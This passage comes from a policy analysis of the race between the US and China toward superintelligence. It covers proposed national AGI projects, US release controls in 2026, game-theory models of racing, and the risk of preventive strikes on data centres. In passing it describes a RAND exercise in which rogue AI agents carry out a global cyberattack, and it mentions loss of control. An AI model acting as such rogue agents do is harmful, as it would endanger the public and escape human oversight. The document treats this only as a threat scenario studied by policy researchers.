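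Harris and Harris support a national project but are nearly as worried about who would control it. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They suggest borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, such as requiring several people to approve major decisions independently. Nuclear command is a limited model, though, because an officer decides only whether to fire and at what, while the operator of a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything. Harris and Harris would also protect whistleblowers and have overseers talk directly to researchers, since some laboratories filter what officials hear. These safeguards would have to be in place before the AI became powerful enough to need them.

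*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is another plan for a project under direct US government control. It includes continuous checks on whether the project is on course to control systems more intelligent than people. If it is not, the government should still be free to abandon rapid development.

Keeping the state out has a similar problem, because it would leave a handful of unelected executives to decide who gets access to frontier models. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, written after Anthropic had withheld some of its Mythos model's capabilities from customers, calls such decisions a new form of power and asks who should hold it.

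### American controls on releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing.

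Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes this as a directive to halt foreign use, but Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and did not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this sort of process should become the long-term default. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in early July.

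Critics from different political camps have called this licensing in practice, including the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that a company asked to delay a release now knows what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. That October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

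The legal basis for licensing frontier models is thin. A June article in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. Export controls nonetheless kept two models off the market for 19 days. MINT Research (2026) reports that members of the House introduced two competing bills on emergency powers over frontier models on 23 July. One, the FRONTIER Act, would put the Commerce Department in charge.

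The government's motives are also in dispute. Anthropic had tried to limit military uses of its models, and the Defense Department had responded by trying to label the company a supply-chain risk. In the Transformer opinion piece *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Conner suspects that the export controls were part of this feud, but accepts that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly. Whatever the government's motives were, with secret rules a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, and nobody outside would know why.

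None of this amounts to a national project, because the government is not directing the research or pooling the companies' chips. The Genesis Mission, a separate programme Trump launched in November 2025, does link the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data, but it aims to speed up scientific discovery.

The June order would also be poorly suited to managing an intelligence explosion. The NSA's tests measure hacking ability, which may not reflect a model's ability to do AI research. And early access is tied to a planned release, so it would not cover a company's strongest model if the company kept that model for its own researchers.

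### Whether China has such a project

Much of the American case rests on the belief that China is racing too. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, though he did not yet see one. Harris and Harris think it may have begun. They cite a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, announced in January 2025, and reports that DeepSeek had required some employees to hand in their passports. They value the investment at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, though it is worth about $137 billion at market exchange rates. Even the higher figure is less than half of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

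Specialists on China disagree about whether its government is pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI, and described a strategy that covers everything from chips to applications (Chan, 2026). Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that AGI is now part of Beijing's programme for modernising the country. He points to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Under what officials call the "new national system", state bodies, elite laboratories and companies work towards shared goals.

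The two readings may conflict less than they seem to. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a city with large computing centres and its own AGI initiatives. These initiatives expose AI to real industrial and social problems to make it more general. If that approach works, a policy of putting AI into factories and public services could also be a way to reach AGI.

CNAS examines China's intentions through four lenses and concludes that its approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Whether there is a race therefore depends partly on American policy. Chinese leaders who are undecided about AGI might well decide to pursue it if they saw the United States launch a crash programme to get it first.

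### How officials might decide

CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they would intervene to stop China from developing AGI. RAND has run exercises on closely related decisions.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario in which participants advise the president after a simulated National Security Advisor presents them with a crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

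Participants first questioned whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to have enough expertise of its own to judge both. To speed up American companies, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a standing arrangement for cooperation between the government and AI developers.

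Participants disagreed about how far to go. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

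Six discussions can't show how a real president would act. The participants knew that nobody would suffer for their mistakes, and the scenario included a Chinese crash programme, whose existence is a main point of dispute. The second turn moved on to the American company, so they did not have to deal with China's reaction to their advice. The exercise is more useful as evidence of what the decision would depend on. Participants given the same facts gave opposite advice because they disagreed about whether AGI confers a lasting advantage and how dangerous it is.

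A companion exercise suggests that governments might lack the facts they need to choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI, and many thought the government currently lacks the means to respond to such an attack.

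## The race between states and what game theory says about it

Whether a government should race to superintelligence depends partly on what its rivals will do, and their choice depends on what they expect that government to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. It helps to identify the beliefs that would make racing sensible or reckless, but it can't forecast what Washington or Beijing will do.

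### Arms races, security dilemmas and finish lines

In an arms race, each state builds weapons because the other is building them, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. The balance between the two fleets is what matters, and a state that falls behind one year can catch up the next.

Many arms races grow out of a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. The steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, even if neither wants a war. The problem is worst when neither can tell whether the other's preparations are defensive or offensive.

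A race with a finish line differs from a security dilemma because whoever finishes first takes most of the prize, as when companies compete for a patent. A state can ease a security dilemma by showing that it means no harm, but reassurance helps less in such a race because the loser will have to live with whatever the winner later decides.

The competition between the United States and China is better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race. The same data centre can train a model for drug discovery or for cyberwarfare, and Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power very differently. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology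 and not a weapon, though the competition could include one in military AI.

Whether the race between states has a finish line depends on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that without such an advantage the competition has no clear end, just as there is no "GDP race", and countries that fall behind may catch up. A lasting advantage over nuclear powers is doubtful, so the competition looks most like a security dilemma in which each side fears that a decisive advantage may be possible.

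### When restraint becomes stable

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same payoffs in one of their tables and caution that little about the numbers matters except their order.

A state does better by racing whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950.

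Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe that costs both states 10. One state's expected payoffs become:

| Outcome | No catastrophe | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

When *d* is above 0.1, a lone racer expects less than 3, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because it faces the danger either way. At *d* = 0.2, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning neither state can do better by changing course alone.

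Which outcome they reach depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. Holding back is the better choice for a state that puts the chance of its rival holding back above 0.1/*d*. This threshold is 50% at *d* = 0.2 and 20% at *d* = 0.5.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. It argues that building them was a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them is a stag hunt under mutual assured destruction, so each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will.

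The table assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely with one racer or two. If it were more than 10 percentage points more likely with two, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

### RAND's models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a more general version in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance *x*, less than a half, of developing AGI first. If either accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

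Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the gain is more than the shared cost, *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. Two governments that put the shared cost at 10 would both race, while two that put it at 30 could both hold back. Governments could make restraint stable by narrowing the gap in value between first and second place, even if the technology became no safer.

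Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds. Players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but AGI would end this game, so the threat weakens as AGI approaches. In a simpler version without retaliation, each country commits to one pace, and *p* is the chance that a round passes without AGI. With a shared cost of 10, the net temptation to accelerate in the example is 14. Restraint is stable only if its benefits in each round before AGI exceed those of accelerating alone by more than 14(1 − *p*)/*p*. This threshold is about 1.6 when AGI is on average ten rounds away (*p* = 0.9), but 14 when it is on average two rounds away (*p* = 0.5). An agreement would therefore be much easier to reach early.

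*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the options open to the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI breakthroughs each make the rivalry worse when added to the model. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

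Repetition can therefore help in one RAND model and hurt in another. Repeated games often have several equilibria, so continued dealings between the two countries are not reassuring in themselves.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the bleakest result. It defines a state's payoff as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any pause for safety counts as a loss and both states cut safety to the lowest level they can. The payoff includes no penalty for a catastrophe, so this result depends on governments caring only about their relative position.

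### How skill, safety and hostility interact

The models so far offer a choice between racing and holding back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead let each competitor choose how much safety to give up:

1. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
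3. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.
4. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A larger *μ* means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, which always makes the race safer. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

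| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less hostility makes a disaster less likely, and in these examples more teams make it more likely. More surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know their own skill or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. But when skill counts for little and hostility is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own.

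This complicates the case for openness between rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start through miscalculation, whereas Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with accidents. Both could be right, in which case openness would make such wars less likely but accidents more likely.

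### Whether AGI lacks the nuclear brake

The first-strike model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, also includes an upfront cost of acting, *I*. With *p* as the chance of success and *D* as the loss from failure, a nuclear strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

If *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed 910 when *p* is 0.1, but only about 12 when *p* is 0.9. A rival's second-strike capability makes a strike less attractive by keeping *p* low, and a more destructive war does so by raising *D*.

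Tan argues that AGI has no such brake. Let *p* now be the chance that the first AGI is safe, and suppose the winner takes the whole prize, *V*. The state that deploys first expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. Its rival expects −(1 − *p*)*D*, because an AI catastrophe would harm both. The catastrophe term cancels out when a state compares winning with losing, so the state should deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/*p*. At *p* = 0.1 that threshold is 10*I*, whether *D* is 100 or a million.

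Yet unless the prize exceeds 910, the same threshold as in the nuclear case, a state that deploys does worse than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, for example, a state expects −81 if it deploys first and −90 if its rival does, so it deploys, although both would get 0 if neither did.

The mathematics is right, but the lack of an incentive to hold back in the AGI model is largely an assumption. A state that waits in the nuclear model gets a payoff of 0 because its rival waits too, whereas in the AGI model it faces the same risk of catastrophe as if it had deployed, because its rival deploys anyway. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each state should expect the other to keep accelerating.

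Suppose instead that if one state waits, its rival deploys with probability *r*. The threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.1, it is 10 if the rival is certain to deploy, 100 if *r* is 0.9 and 460 if *r* is 0.5. Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold tenfold, because the threshold then depends on the size of the catastrophe again.

This also weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race by itself. If each government was certain that the other would deploy, learning from a disaster that *D* was larger would not change what either did. But if the disaster also led each to think the other had become more cautious, *r* would fall and both would have more reason to wait.

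Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs:

- Sharing the prize. If *p* is 0.5 and the other figures stay the same, the loser would need a share of about 49.5% to make the race as cautious as the two states would jointly want. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share.
- Requiring developers to put up money, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The full amount would be twice the cost of global ruin to each side. Tan admits that nobody could pay this, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

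Tan expects better monitoring to calm the race while both states are far from AGI, but a state that learns its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Whether a trustworthy state should try to win

Many supporters of racing accept that AGI is dangerous and conclude that the most responsible state should build it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

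1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Another state is already racing or is likely to.

Supporters such as Aschenbrenner add that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent. Some also argue that going slowly would do little for safety, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work.

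Tan's model includes a version of this argument. A state that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's gains an extra benefit from deploying first, equal to *D* times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If *D* = 100, the extra benefit is 10. This is more than the cost of acting, so the government would deploy even if its AI were otherwise worthless.

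That is reasonable if the government is right about its rival and the rival is sure to deploy. But both governments can believe the same thing, in which case they race harder the more they fear a catastrophe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's interests, even if it wins. Making AI follow its operators' intentions would not prevent misuse, preventive war or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Many remedies are political, and legislation and diplomacy take time. Racing also undermines technical safety work. Tests for dangerous behaviour help little if nobody will stop when a model fails, and if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

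They also doubt that a winner would gain as much as supporters expect, so they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This change is too small to support their argument. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back now both yield 3, but if the rival races, racing still yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race.

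Their case is stronger if a catastrophe would be much worse than losing, a possibility they raise but do not include in their table. It also depends on their claim that a state can influence whether its rival races. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too, whereas agreements with inspections and penalties could make racing less attractive. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

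The argument that a trustworthy state must win the race is strongest when the rival is reckless and cannot be influenced. If the rival is undecided, racing could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster at whatever pace AI advances, rather than choose between winning the race and slowing it down. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

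### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers this somewhat accurate for China but notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. Those companies also compete with each other, so they might keep racing even if the US and Chinese governments both preferred restraint. The models also leave out voters. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

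More participants make trust harder to sustain. If a state has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to any number of participants and warns that cooperation among them would increase the expected damage if it sped up deployment and they were not charged a fee to cover the added risk.

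Rival states are also rarely equal in capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) extends the RAND model to include a capability gap between two states. It argues that pausing work on superintelligence could be in the states' own interests, depending on that gap, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm an uncontrolled system would cause.

Models that treat AGI as a single event may also overstate the pressure on states to race. If progress is gradual, second place is worth more, and states have time to observe each other and respond. An intelligence explosion would remove much of that time, so winner-takes-all models are most relevant to the fastest scenarios.

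Finally, the rival may not be racing. Specialists disagree about China's aims. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that an AGI race had not begun, noting that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and developers were releasing the weights of many leading models. Washington has since become much more involved, but Rendall and colleagues still thought in 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrasted this with President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

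Talk of a race can affect policy even if nobody has decided to try to be the first to build superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk leads governments to weaken regulation at home and cooperate only cautiously abroad, while they all profess support for "responsible AI".

In the payoff table at *d* = 0.2, if the United States wrongly expects China to race and therefore races itself, its expected payoff falls from 3 to 2. If China then starts racing in response, each country's expected payoff is −1.

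## When fear of a rival's AI could lead to a preventive attack

A state that expects to lose a race to superintelligence could speed up, accept defeat, or launch a preventive attack on the leader. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states choose to attack even when neither side is foolish or badly informed.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gave is that states bluff about their strength, so each misjudges what the other would accept. But he also showed that even states that judge each other correctly can fight if power is shifting between them. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but no court or police force will make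 it keep them once it is stronger. The declining state knows this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

This is a commitment problem because the rising state cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger, even if its promises now are sincere. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), stressed that the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause a war. A slowly rising state can keep its rival content with a series of small concessions.

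Suppose two states compete over benefits worth 1 a year for the next ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything. War now is therefore worth 5 − *c* to the declining state, where *c* is what it would lose by fighting. To keep the peace, the rising state could hand over all of this year's benefits, worth 1. But from next year the declining state would have only a 5% chance of winning a war, so it could expect only about 0.05 a year for the remaining nine years. Peace is worth at most 1.45 to the declining state, so it does better by attacking now if *c* is below 3.55.

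Both states would do better by splitting the benefits equally for ten years, which would give each 5 without a war. The rising state would promise this, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was dominant.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45% next year, peace would be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.45, or 5.05, which is more than the state could gain from a war that cost nothing. In this theory, an intelligence explosion is alarming because it could make a gradual shift in power sudden.

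The declining state also has to estimate how likely the shift is. Suppose it thinks the rival has only a 20% chance of gaining dominance, and that otherwise the balance will stay even and give the declining state 0.5 a year. Peace is then worth up to 4.69, and war is the better choice only if *c* is below 0.31. The last column of this table assumes that the only downside of war is the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which the attacker would lose 100, or ten times everything at stake over the decade.

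| Chance that the rival gains dominance | War pays if it costs less than | War pays if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.55 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1.53 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.3% |
| 12% or less | Never pays | Never pays |

Two governments with the same information about military strength could make opposite decisions about whether to attack because they had different beliefs about AI. But even a government that was certain its rival would become dominant would need to be very confident that it could avoid nuclear retaliation.

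A strike on data centres would aim to delay the rival rather than defeat it. In the example, each year of delay lets the attacker keep 0.5 instead of 0.05, a gain of 0.45. Two years would be worth 0.9 if the rival were otherwise certain to dominate, but only 0.18 if the chance of that were 20%. The attacker would gain more if it could use the time to build superintelligence itself, but its rival would then have the same reason to attack.

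Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. That would solve the underlying problem, but only if both sides trusted the method before power began to shift.

### RAND's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, developed a framework of the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in the final version. (Jack Clark, who writes this newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.) They apply to AGI as follows:

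- The expected shift in power. A fast intelligence explosion could produce a larger and quicker shift than any in modern history. If AGI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.
- How well an attack would work. Frontier training depends on a small number of large data centres, which makes an attack more tempting. But bombs would not destroy the researchers' knowledge or any model weights stored elsewhere.
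- What an attack would cost. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each could also retaliate with cyberattacks, trade embargoes or conventional missiles. A covert cyberattack might cost much less than a bombing raid.
- Whether conflict seems inevitable. A state may tolerate a rival's rise if it expects the rival to leave it alone, as Britain tolerated the rise of the United States around 1900. It is more likely to attack if it expects war, or extreme demands backed by the threat of war.

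Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to develop it will keep its lead. Aschenbrenner and other supporters of a national project want American leaders to hold these beliefs.

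Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The final version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this finding to preventive attacks in general, which would include limited strikes. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, describes how a country that alone had AGI could deploy millions of autonomous drones and overwhelm its rivals' cyber defences, so it might be tempted to attack before they developed AGI too.

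The prize is about the same size in both cases, so it does not explain this difference. Suppose a state with AGI has a 95% chance of winning a war today but expects an even balance from next year. War now is worth 9.5 minus the state's losses from fighting, and peace is worth at most 5.5, so war is the better choice if those losses are below 4. The limit is similar, at 3.55, for a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. A better explanation is that a state with AGI would know that the technology worked, and might have new weapons that reduced its losses in an attack. Even so, the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking.

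Clark thinks the risk of conflict probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. But a leader who takes AGI seriously might also take loss of control seriously and, like some participants in RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, favour an understanding with China.

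A government that cannot tell how close its rival is to AGI might attack to be safe, or wait because the threat may be a false alarm, according to another RAND paper, summarised on the Argentine page *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

### Reasons to think states would hold back

Rendall and colleagues accept that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but they give several reasons why AI might be different. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could. Finally, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A training run for a dangerous system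 may look much like one for a commercial chatbot, so a government would struggle to justify the attack to its allies and its own public.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it was. After the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models and the company's declaration about accelerating progress, officials may still doubt that superintelligence is close, but they are less likely to dismiss the idea outright. Fear of nuclear retaliation is a more durable reason for restraint because it does not depend on officials' ignorance about AI.

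Yet Rendall and colleagues don't think it guarantees peace. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The comparison is limited, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes his military chiefs favoured. He was also responding to missiles, which analysts could not mistake for a civilian project in satellite and spy-plane images.

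War could also start over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. This could happen without either government deciding to bomb a data centre.

### What happened when states faced this choice

American officials faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when they considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy instructed his envoy Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, concluded that an attack would at best shut down China's nuclear facilities for perhaps four to five years. He also thought a Chinese bomb would not change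 the balance of power enough to justify the military risks and political costs of an attack. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

The decision not to attack in 1964 fits RAND's framework well. Officials expected a Chinese bomb to shift power only modestly, and they thought an attack would delay it only temporarily and have serious consequences. Conflict also turned out not to be inevitable, as President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 and the two countries began to cooperate against the Soviet Union. An attack in 1964 would have been easier than one today because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But few American officials then thought a bomb could give China permanent dominance, which some people now fear from superintelligence.

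States have launched preventive attacks on weaker rivals. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Saddam Hussein then expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered and dismantled only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one. Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help was more successful, because Syria never replaced it.

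In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were in open conflict again.

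Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons at the time of these attacks, so their restraint afterwards is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond. The attacks also delayed some programmes much longer than others, depending on whether the target could rebuild and still wanted to. Iraq and Iran are probably better comparisons than Syria for a state with its own engineers and many data centres.

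A government may also attack a threat that does not exist. Preventive attack was debated extensively in Washington after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 (RAND, 2006). In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because it suspected Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later established that Iraq no longer had them. How close a rival is to superintelligence might be even harder to judge from outside, since Iraq's past programmes had at least left factories and records to look for.

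### The dispute over CNAS's report

The question of attacking data centres reached a wide audience in September 2026, after CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme and served on the National Security Council staff under President Obama. He recommends that the United States "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Neither his list of recommendations nor the CNAS summary that contains it mentions bombing.

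Stokes discusses attacks in the body of the report, as options for a "laggard state" whose rival is ahead. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as suggesting that such a state could sabotage its rival's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also raises the possibility of military strikes on data centres, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. But according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French site Developpez.com, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

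At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and worked from the science to its policy implications. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) that he acknowledged strikes could draw the two countries into all-out war.

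Many headlines blurred these distinctions. For example, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents was titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. Stokes had not called for an attack, and an exercise might convince officials that attacking would be a mistake. But he had asked agencies to start preparing for the possibility, so critics had a basis for their concern. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in the future, and warned that doing so could start a war between two nuclear powers.

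Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for strikes. He says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and warns that its arrival may not be a single event or visible to outsiders. In the worked example, a government that accepted both points would think its rival's chance of dominance was well below 100%, and so would have little reason to attack.

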